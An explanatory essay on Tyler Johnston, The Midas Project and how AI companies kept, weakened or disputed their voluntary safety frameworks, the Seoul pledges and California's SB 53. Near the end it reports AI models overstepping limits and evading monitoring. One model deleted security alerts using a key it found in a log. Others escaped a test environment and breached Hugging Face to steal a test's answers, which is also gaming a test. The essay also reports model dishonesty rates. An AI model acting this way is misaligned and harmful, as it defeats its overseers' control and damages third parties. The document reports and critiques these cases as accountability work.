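# Tyler Johnston on voluntary AI safety commitments and binding regulation

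## Who Tyler Johnston is and how he defended voluntary commitments in 2024

Tyler Johnston is the founder and executive director of The Midas Project, a US nonprofit that presses AI companies to adopt safety policies and tracks whether they keep them. He founded it in June 2024, after several years in animal advocacy. Johnston studied English literature at Harvard, spent a summer at the Good Food Institute researching investment in alternative proteins, and then joined The Humane League, a group that campaigns for better treatment of farmed animals, where his job was to talk to food companies. When the freelance writer Amber interviewed him in those years, he expected to stay in animal welfare and doubted that the time had come for a public campaign about AI. By the launch of The Midas Project, he had changed his mind and was also on the board of PauseAI, which wants to halt development of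 the most powerful systems.

Much of his public argument since then concerns what an AI company's safety promises are worth when no law enforces them. A voluntary commitment here is a public promise that no law requires the company to make or keep. The most detailed ones are safety frameworks, published documents that describe which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and in 2024 people often used "RSP" for any company's framework.

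The core of a framework is an if-then rule. For example, a company might write that if tests show a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will hold the model back until it has safeguards that block such help. The company picks the tests, runs them and interprets the results, and it can also rewrite the rule.

### Public pressure while the law catches up

Johnston explained his reasoning in The Midas Project's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He started from the idea of a market failure, in which everyone follows their own incentives and the public ends up worse off. AI companies are in a race, so even the most worried of them has to move fast and cut corners. He wrote that consumers broadly think the risks are serious and want the industry to slow down, but that this belief has little to do with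 their daily experience of AI products, and they have no obvious way to act on it together as customers.

Johnston called regulation, the usual answer to a market failure, the solution he found most promising, but he thought it was not coming quickly enough. Even a faster government would have to legislate before anyone knew which guardrails would be most useful. In the meantime, companies were mostly choosing their own guardrails, and their incentives did not clearly reward choosing well. Campaigners could change those incentives by embarrassing companies that lagged behind.

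One of these steps also counts against the plan, because if nobody knows which guardrails work, campaigners don't know what to demand. A former Humane League campaigner had raised this problem in a comment on *Corporate campaigns work*, a 2023 forum post that urged AI safety groups to copy the animal movement. The commenter wrote that food companies are happy to promise that they care about animal welfare but much more reluctant to name a certified standard, because a specific promise exposes them to liability. The commenter feared that AI companies' pledges at the time were similarly vague.

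Johnston's model was the campaign for cage-free eggs, which he had explained to Amber. Campaigners first show a company in private that its customers dislike battery cages. If that fails, they go public with demonstrations, social media and opinion pieces in the local paper until the bad publicity costs the company more than the reform would. Then they take that example to the next company, which may give in before any campaign starts. The approach depends on a credible threat. He said the cage-free share of farmed hens had risen slowly from 3% to 5% before 2015 and then climbed to 36%.

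In the launch post, Johnston called it an open question whether the companies kept their word. *Corporate campaigns work* gives encouraging figures. Almost 1,000 companies had followed through, 88% of those whose deadline had passed. The numbers come from an interested party, an officer at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of this advocacy. Some of the rise is also due to California voters, who banned the sale of eggs from caged hens in 2018. The figures are still the best evidence in Johnston's favour that large companies will spend money to keep promises they could have dropped.

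Whether it carries over to AI depends on a simple comparison, which the former campaigner spelled out in the same comment. A company gives in when

*expected cost of withstanding the campaign ≥ expected cost of meeting the demand.*

For eggs, the right-hand side is small and bounded because a food company pays a low-double-digit percentage more for one ingredient. An AI company that accepts a real constraint may fall behind in a race for an enormous prize, and the commenter could see no obvious limit to that loss. Google went into emergency mode when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, even though Google held more than 90% of web search. The commenter later softened the point because a race also makes every scandal and every month of delay more damaging, which raises the left-hand side too. Nobody in the exchange could tell which side rises faster, and the cage-free record can't show which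 does.

Johnston also warned that his own method, the pressure campaign, can easily reward companies for looking better instead of being better. He made this argument in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a short forum post from before he founded the organisation. In it, he objected to a group that attacked RSPs with advertisements quoting AI leaders' own warnings of catastrophe. He argued that a company that takes more abuse after publishing an imperfect policy than before will learn to publish nothing. He contrasted this with Mercy for Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a welfare pledge even though animals in its supply chain were probably still being abused. One reader answered that if AI leaders really believe they may cause a catastrophe, the public should hear about it and be outraged. That is a fair reply, and Johnston agreed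 that the public should know, but he objected to using those admissions to attack a company's safety policy.

### The campaign against Cognition

The Midas Project launched with a campaign aimed at Cognition, a startup founded in late 2023 and already valued at $2 billion. Its product, Devin, is a coding agent that browses the web and writes and runs its own code. Johnston could not find any safety policy from the company, and it had not answered his emails. He asked the public to help pressure Cognition to release a policy based on risk evaluations, as nearly all the leading developers had done or promised to do.

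Readers of The Midas Project's post criticized the choice of Cognition as a target. One pointed out that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, and that the companies training those models posed the gravest risks. Johnston largely agreed. He said he had to start small because campaigns against larger targets need more resources, and Cognition was risky, far behind on safety and too small to ignore him. Animal groups had begun the same way, campaigning against foie gras in local restaurants before working up to McDonald's.

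Another reader doubted that shame would work on a company that sells to other businesses, and suggested that AI companies care more about losing staff and attracting regulation than about their public image. Johnston answered the first objection well, noting that some of the animal movement's best results came from catering firms, which sell to universities and hospitals, and that a public tracker listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers. The reader conceded this point. Johnston took the reader's advice about staff and regulation, which has aged well. A hospital may drop a caterer because its patients care about hens, but it is harder to name a customer who would drop a coding tool over a missing evaluation policy.

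The most awkward question was about who ran The Midas Project. A reader had searched its website for names, found none, and could not rule out that a competitor of Cognition was running the campaign. Johnston replied that the law would require the group to disclose its finances and leadership in annual filings, that campaign groups such as Greenpeace don't list their staff either, and that he wanted to protect contributors from powerful enemies. A second reader noted that Greenpeace is old and famous, whereas a new organisation still has to earn its credibility. The second reader's argument was stronger, because The Midas Project's main demand is disclosure.

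Late in 2024 Johnston assessed The Midas Project's results on its funding page at Manifund, a site where charitable projects seek donations. With less than $25,000 and help from volunteers, the group had run the Cognition campaign, co-led a petition against OpenAI and built a platform that monitors changes to AI companies' safety policies. Cognition had responded with an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may do with a product but not whether the company has tested it for danger. "We do not have a strong track record of success on our key goals," Johnston wrote. He explained that companies don't take the threat to their reputation seriously until a campaign reaches some critical mass. That may be right, and it fits what he had said about credible threats in the egg campaigns. But any small campaign would explain failure this way, and one attempt can't show whether the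 campaign was too small or the method doesn't work on AI companies. Johnston said he would consider winding the group down or changing its strategy if it didn't eventually show signs of clear impact.

### Would companies drop their frameworks?

Johnston defended voluntary commitments most fully in a long comment on *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, an essay by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht posted on the same forum on 29 July 2024. Hermle and Leicht argued that AI developers had become ordinary profit-seeking corporations and that outsiders should treat them that way. In their view, staying at the frontier takes so much computing power that only investors and technology giants can pay for it, and they will not fund a company that might shelve a finished model on ethical grounds. A developer that starts with better motives must therefore act like any other profit-seeking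 company or lose its funding to one that does. Their main example was OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's offer to hire the staff helped force his return within days.

They concluded from this that an RSP has no outside enforcer, is "valid exactly as long as company leadership decides it is", and "can and will easily be discarded" once it becomes inconvenient. They thought publicity would not make up for the lack of enforcement, since Meta had published no framework and had suffered no visible consequences.

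Johnston disclosed that he worked for an organisation that promotes self-governance and might be biased, then disputed the premise that competition destroys every company that fails to maximise profit. If it did, most industries would pay bare-minimum wages and cut every corner they could. He argued that large companies routinely forgo profit because of error, habit, a comfortable market position or their leaders' values. He thought there was a good chance that Apple would have a carbon-neutral supply chain in 2030 and still lead its market. Investors had also put large sums into OpenAI, which capped their returns, and into Anthropic, which had bound itself to a public purpose.

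The Apple example is a forecast, and it has the same weakness as the egg example, because Apple can estimate the cost of carbon neutrality in advance. The point about investors is stronger. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from profit-seeking investors while letting self-appointed individuals override those investors and sacrifice profit. So investors will fund companies that are not pure profit-maximisers, at least on paper. But nothing in that finding shows that these individuals must sacrifice profit, and Johnston himself believed that OpenAI had quietly changed the details of its profit cap.

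Johnston called Hermle and Leicht's claim about the frameworks "far too strong". He never denied that a company *can* drop its framework, which follows from the commitment being voluntary. His reasons all concern whether a company *will* drop it, and how easily.

Johnston first argued that a company that abandons its promise looks hypocritical to the public, regulators, staff and business partners. This is true if the company renounces the promise openly, but it can also quietly loosen a threshold in a revised version that few people will compare with the old one. Someone has to read both documents and object publicly, and Johnston granted that the quality of a company's RSP had so far brought it no public or political scrutiny. He was optimistic that this would change and said he was working on it. The argument from reputation therefore depends partly on the success of watchdogs like his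 own, which in 2024 had yet to win a campaign. He did have an answer on Meta, which by then had promised a framework, as had most other leading developers.

His next reason was bureaucratic lock-in, meaning that large organisations create teams and procedures easily but struggle to get rid of them. But the AI companies of 2024 were young and changing fast. Caputo reported in Lawfare that October that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the company replaced its original board. Routine may also keep a testing team testing for years, but it doesn't secure the more important part of the promise, holding back a lucrative model, because that decision belongs to the chief executive.

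Johnston was least sure of his argument about liability. A company that advertises its safety practices to customers or investors and then drops them might face claims for deceptive advertising or fraud. He had no examples and told readers to take the idea with a grain of salt. The threat of liability would be a real deterrent to a company that keeps advertising a promise it has stopped keeping. It is much weaker against one that announces the change first, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague from the start. The argument also concedes that the voluntary promise here depends on binding law for its force.

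His last reason was that many leaders and employees of AI companies had worried about the technology long before it made money, so profit was a poor guide to what they would do. He took the employees especially seriously because he agreed with Hermle and Leicht that real power lies with whoever controls the computing hardware, data, algorithms and talent, regardless of the corporate charter.

Its effect is harder to predict. Concerned staff can resign, as many at OpenAI did, but then they no longer restrain anyone. Speaking up is also difficult. Ferreras quotes an open letter in which AI company employees complain that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". A sincerely worried executive may also conclude that the safest course is to stay ahead of less careful rivals, which is an argument for relaxing the framework.

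Together, these reasons discourage dropping a framework mainly when the stakes are moderate. They show much less about the case Hermle and Leicht cared about, in which keeping the promise means losing the race.

Johnston partly agreed with Hermle and Leicht. He suggested that they could more defensibly claim that the fragility of RSPs favours binding solutions like legislation, or at least treating RSPs as one fallible safeguard among many. They still disagreed about whether frameworks help or hinder legislation. Hermle and Leicht thought frameworks hinder it by reassuring politicians and by making the companies' own draft the starting point for any statute. Johnston replied that independent experts had helped to develop the frameworks. He also said he remembered voluntary measures growing into sensible regulation in other industries, but he could not find the source, so he raised the point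 as a question. Neither side offered evidence on whether frameworks help or hinder legislation. California later made frameworks part of its law through SB 53, which requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Johnston ended his comment by saying that AI labs need "fierce scrutiny and binding constraints", but that he was still not ready to write off what they might do voluntarily.

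## The Seoul pledges and how companies revised their safety policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the AI summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. This was the first big deadline for the kind of voluntary commitment Johnston had defended. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral AI in France, Zhipu in China, and Samsung and Naver in South Korea.

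Under the Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also agreed that their frameworks would name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the companies would stay below them, and set out what they would do if a model reached one. The UK government announced that the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk low enough.

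The same text allowed the companies to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they told the public and gave their reasons. A company that does so can rewrite its framework without breaking the Seoul commitments.

### How Johnston graded the frameworks

On the day of the deadline, Johnston published the Seoul Tracker, which grades each company's framework against the commitments. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results nine days later. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled all of the commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, lists four of those ten as having partly complied and six as having fallen short. The Midas Project gave some credit to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for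 addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers, but it found all the risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

Johnston wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that compliance and quality were both "much worse than I would have hoped". He saw little urgency or rigour in the frameworks, which people had hoped would start a race to the top, with companies competing on safety to win talent and public trust. People had also hoped the frameworks would serve as a laboratory for regulation, with companies trying different practices and governments writing the best ones into law. Johnston had relied on a version of this idea himself in 2024. It required policies that differed in useful ways, but he thought they differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

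As the deadline approached, Johnston had already singled out hedged promises by Meta and Google. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which Johnston read as a promise to do it when it suited Meta. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston implied that nothing in the Seoul commitments excused companies if their rivals did worse. He thought it was good for companies to state their intentions publicly, since this might help turn the standards into law, but he didn't consider such hedged statements commitments.

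Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take" on the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. The warning is fair, because another grader could easily give a C instead of a B-. Checking whether a company has published a policy takes much less judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025. One of them, NVIDIA, was not among the original sixteen, so at least five of the sixteen were still missing ten months after the deadline.

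In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight earlier commitments, made in 2023, and also found very uneven results. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%, and the average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was only 17%. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise in private would score badly.

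### xAI and the 50% limit

A company that has published a framework can still ignore it, read it narrowly or rewrite it. The Midas Project records such cases on Watchtower, its public log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Johnston's 2024 argument from reputation depended on comparing old and new policies, and Watchtower provides that comparison. Brittney Gallagher goes through the main cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for The Midas Project.

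Her example of a company ignoring its rules is xAI. It had met the Seoul deadline only with a draft, *RMF Draft* (2025), which applied to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI promised an updated version within three months. In May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that the company had missed its own deadline, and credited The Midas Project with noticing. The full framework came out on 20 August.

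It contained one unusually precise rule. xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 50% (xAI, 2025). MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model answers consistently when asked neutrally but explicitly contradicts that answer under pressure.

Six days later xAI published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, for a new coding model. *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", though it acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat. xAI did not mention the 50% limit.

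This was a clear breach. Zach Stein-Perlman's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) points out that the limit had no exception for a model's purpose or abilities. Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, also noticed that xAI had not reported whether the model met its other limit, a maximum answer rate of one in twenty on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A week after his post, he had heard nothing from xAI. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) covered the breach at the end of September and quoted his complaint that xAI was breaking the policy "quietly". xAI had at least published the number, so anyone could find the breach by comparing the two documents.

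Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is a greater risk when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do, so xAI's excuse seems backwards. Stein-Perlman thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If he is right, the limit xAI broke wasn't protecting anyone from the worst outcomes. That would also be a weakness in xAI's framework, which used the limit as its main numerical test for loss of control.

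Gallagher adds that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit, with what she calls an "honesty rate" of 49%. The figure is almost certainly a *dis*honesty rate, because xAI set its limit on dishonesty and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines the MASK measure as the rate at which the model lies. If so, Grok 4.1 lied on about half of the test and passed by one percentage point.

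Whether a model passes can also depend on its settings. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, which covers another xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with step-by-step reasoning on and 63% with it off. The 2025 framework did not specify which setting counted.

### Google's Deep Think update

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. According to Gallagher, the updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

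The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When The Midas Project followed up, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that people had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

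That inference is plausible, but the case against Google is weaker than the one against xAI. Gallagher's account is the only one, and the timing of a release is indirect evidence about what was running a week earlier. The model's identity also matters less than either side suggests, because the rule as Gallagher quotes it applies to a material increase in performance, and a score that more than doubles looks like one whichever model produced it. Google's first reply therefore doesn't answer the question. Its second reply, that it ran new evaluations, would mean it kept its promise if true, but Google did not show the results, so nobody outside could check. Gallagher groups Google with OpenAI, which had a similar dispute over the wording of its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

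### Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic's changes are harder to judge because it published them and gave reasons. The first concerned AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its safeguards for models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons, including security against theft of the model's weights. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders" or insiders under a foreign state's control. Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones under such control. Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place.

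In the forum thread *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He understood the new exclusion to cover any employee with access to systems that process the weights, which might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in through a hacked employee's access, so he doubted that the company could keep them out without meeting the old standard. The timing also made him suspect that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard when it needed to. He granted that there were innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up.

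Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" in its update log. It defended the change more fully in the policy's changelog, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints. There it argued that the weapons threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they are more likely to get that access through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model anyway. For models that automate AI research, it said the danger was mainly that the model itself would sabotage the company's work. Greenblatt found the argument about AI research weak, because a stolen model could greatly speed up the work of a less careful developer.

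One reader of the thread offered the best general defence of revisions like this, arguing that a company learns more about a poorly understood risk as the decision approaches and may rationally conclude that a lower bar is enough. The reader valued the policies more as a record of how companies were thinking at a given time than as promises. Greenblatt replied that outsiders need to see a policy early enough to criticise it, and that changing a rule just as it starts to apply denies them that chance. He allowed that a reasonable company might sometimes do this, but thought people should consider it somewhat bad by default. The reader was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies could set a period for public comment before a change takes effect.

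Greenblatt's worry is well founded, because when a company revises its policy a week before the rule applies, outsiders can't tell whether the revision is honest or convenient. A comment period would help them tell the difference.

 Under its current rules, Anthropic has to publish a new version only on or before the day it takes effect.

### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, and announced it openly. In earlier versions of the RSP, the company had committed not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if they weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that pledge and separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security strong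 enough to stop state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for the industry.

The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It also said that the federal government had lost interest in safety rules, and that some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

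Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Karnofsky said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. But this pressure is a serious problem for any if-then rule when the same company runs the test and bears the consequences of failing it, and stricter consequences make the results harder to trust.

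In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its reasons for going ahead. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because since the policy's second version a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, and they valued the Risk Reports. They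 also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the added transparency. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead, instead of starting from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals lagged.

A version of the pause survives in an appendix. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In both situations, it would lose relatively little ground by delaying. Anthropic has also clarified that it can still pause at other times, which it was already free to do before it wrote any policy.

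The argument that policies should change as knowledge improves justifies only part of this rewrite. Ambiguous test results are new knowledge, and so is the discovery that some safeguards are harder to build than expected. But competition and politics make a promise harder to keep without changing the danger. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals pressed on, "has not yet arisen". It deserves credit for saying so before a crisis, but this also means the company gave up the pledge before ever having to pause under it.

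Anthropic was far more open about its policy changes than xAI or Google. It explained the rewrite in a long public post, and it even logged the 2025 footnote with a reason, although it did little to draw attention to it. Anthropic has a good defence under the Seoul text, which allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. But the same clause appears to let a company drop its promise not to deploy, as long as it explains why.

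### Gallagher's endorsement of the 2024 prediction

After describing Anthropic's reasons, Gallagher writes "This was predicted" and quotes Hermle and Leicht's claim that companies would easily discard their RSPs once these became inconvenient. Johnston had called that claim "far too strong" less than two years before his own organisation published Gallagher's article.

Evidence from outside The Midas Project also supports Gallagher's view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and Axios notes that several reviewers share its concerns. But the finding about Anthropic, at least, matches the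 company's own documents.

The index also fits poorly with Johnston's argument from reputation. Anthropic still came first, with a C+, a little over four months after it dropped its best-known promise. Williams and Freund report that some people did lose trust in the company over the change. But a ranking compares companies with each other, so when the leading ones all weaken their commitments, none looks worse than its rivals. Johnston's argument about bureaucratic lock-in held up better, since the ASL-3 protections Anthropic had already built stayed in place after it dropped the pledge to pause.

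So Hermle and Leicht were right about the part of the frameworks they cared about most, though "easily" is still open to dispute. Anthropic took two and a half years to drop the pledge, and felt it owed the public a long explanation and new reporting duties. Watchtower doesn't show how typical these cases are, because it collects changes and alleged violations but not promises that companies kept.

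The endorsement is Gallagher's, and the article does not mention Johnston's 2024 comment. Johnston's closest known statement is the verdict he gave with the Seoul Tracker in February 2025. He complained then that the promises were late and vague, not that companies had abandoned them, and he still hoped companies would do more as they came under pressure to prove that the public could trust them.

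## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

No law had been written to make the companies that signed the Seoul commitments follow their own frameworks. That changed in California on 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect and required large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Less than six weeks later, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the act, the first public allegation of its kind.

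### What the law requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's stronger predecessor, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which SB 53 then followed. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident in which the model gives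 expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't set thresholds itself. When a company releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and the steps it took under the framework, which it can do in a system card.

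A company may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. The wording seems to let a company work under a weaker rule for up to a month before telling the public, a delay that Anthropic's own policy doesn't allow.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The text has no good-faith defence for a company that breaks its framework, although the penalty depends on severity, so an honest mistake might reduce it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law doesn't explain how to count violations.

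### The missing safeguards

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to risk ratings. A model counts as High if it can remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests. In one test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

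OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for security controls, protection against misuse by customers and work on cyberdefence when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. The clause that caused the dispute also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". It holds these safeguards to OpenAI's High standard and refers to an appendix for details. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The clause covers OpenAI's own use of the model because a model that hacks well could do a lot of damage from inside the company.

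The Midas Project said that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. OpenAI had already given this interpretation in a note in the system card, where it called its wording "ambiguous".

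OpenAI did not claim to have the safeguards anyway. Its system monitored staff use of Codex only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. So the dispute is about what the framework required.

The wording of the clause supports The Midas Project's position. The clause sets only one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI described its monitoring of internal Codex use as "large-scale" and did not argue in its note that the deployment was too small to count.

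But OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from the next column of the same table, where it explains the danger. A model with long-range autonomy that could get around sandboxing or monitoring might undermine the company's control over every other risk. If the safeguards exist to deal with that danger, it makes sense to require them only for models that pose it.

The appendix cited in the clause is a problem for OpenAI's reading. It lists several ways for OpenAI to establish that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, and one of them is to show that the model lacks autonomous capability. There would be little point in listing this as a way to meet the requirement if a lack of autonomy meant that the requirement never applied, as OpenAI claimed. The Midas Project's reading is therefore better, although OpenAI's is not absurd.

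The two readings differ on who bears the burden of proof. On The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must show that the model cannot act autonomously in the feared way, and the appendix calls for tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. On OpenAI's reading, the company can proceed until a model demonstrates that it can do so. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on proxies and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that these couldn't settle the question, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work.

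The system card's results are mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one, the model set off too many alarms, found a key to the security monitoring system in a log, deleted the alerts and finished the task. US government testers saw it keep making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also defines long-range autonomy strictly, as the ability to carry out something like an entire severe cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI may have been right about this model, but it lacked the kind of evidence its appendix describes.

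Others who examined the wording sided with The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed. All three often criticise AI companies over safety, so they aren't neutral.

Calvin also complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and this complaint is harder to answer. A company that notices an ambiguity in its rules can fix it before shipping the model. OpenAI instead explained what it had meant on the day it published the system card, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework. If that explanation changed the rule, SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. If it only clarified the rule,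 OpenAI interpreted its own legal duty in its own favour, and nobody was responsible for checking that interpretation before release.

### What the Attorney General did next

In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) covered an interview with Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office was building an AI accountability programme and investigating xAI over sexualised images.

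In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, an AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston, who returned to the argument about safeguards. He recalled that OpenAI had defended itself in February by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy. The model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, he said, "so where are the safeguards now".

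Johnston also thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached Critical, the highest rating. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But he acknowledged some doubt, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in this attack qualified.

The hack shows that the danger the disputed clause addresses was close, since OpenAI's models escaped the company's controls during internal testing within six months of its note. It doesn't prove the February allegation, because it involved later models.

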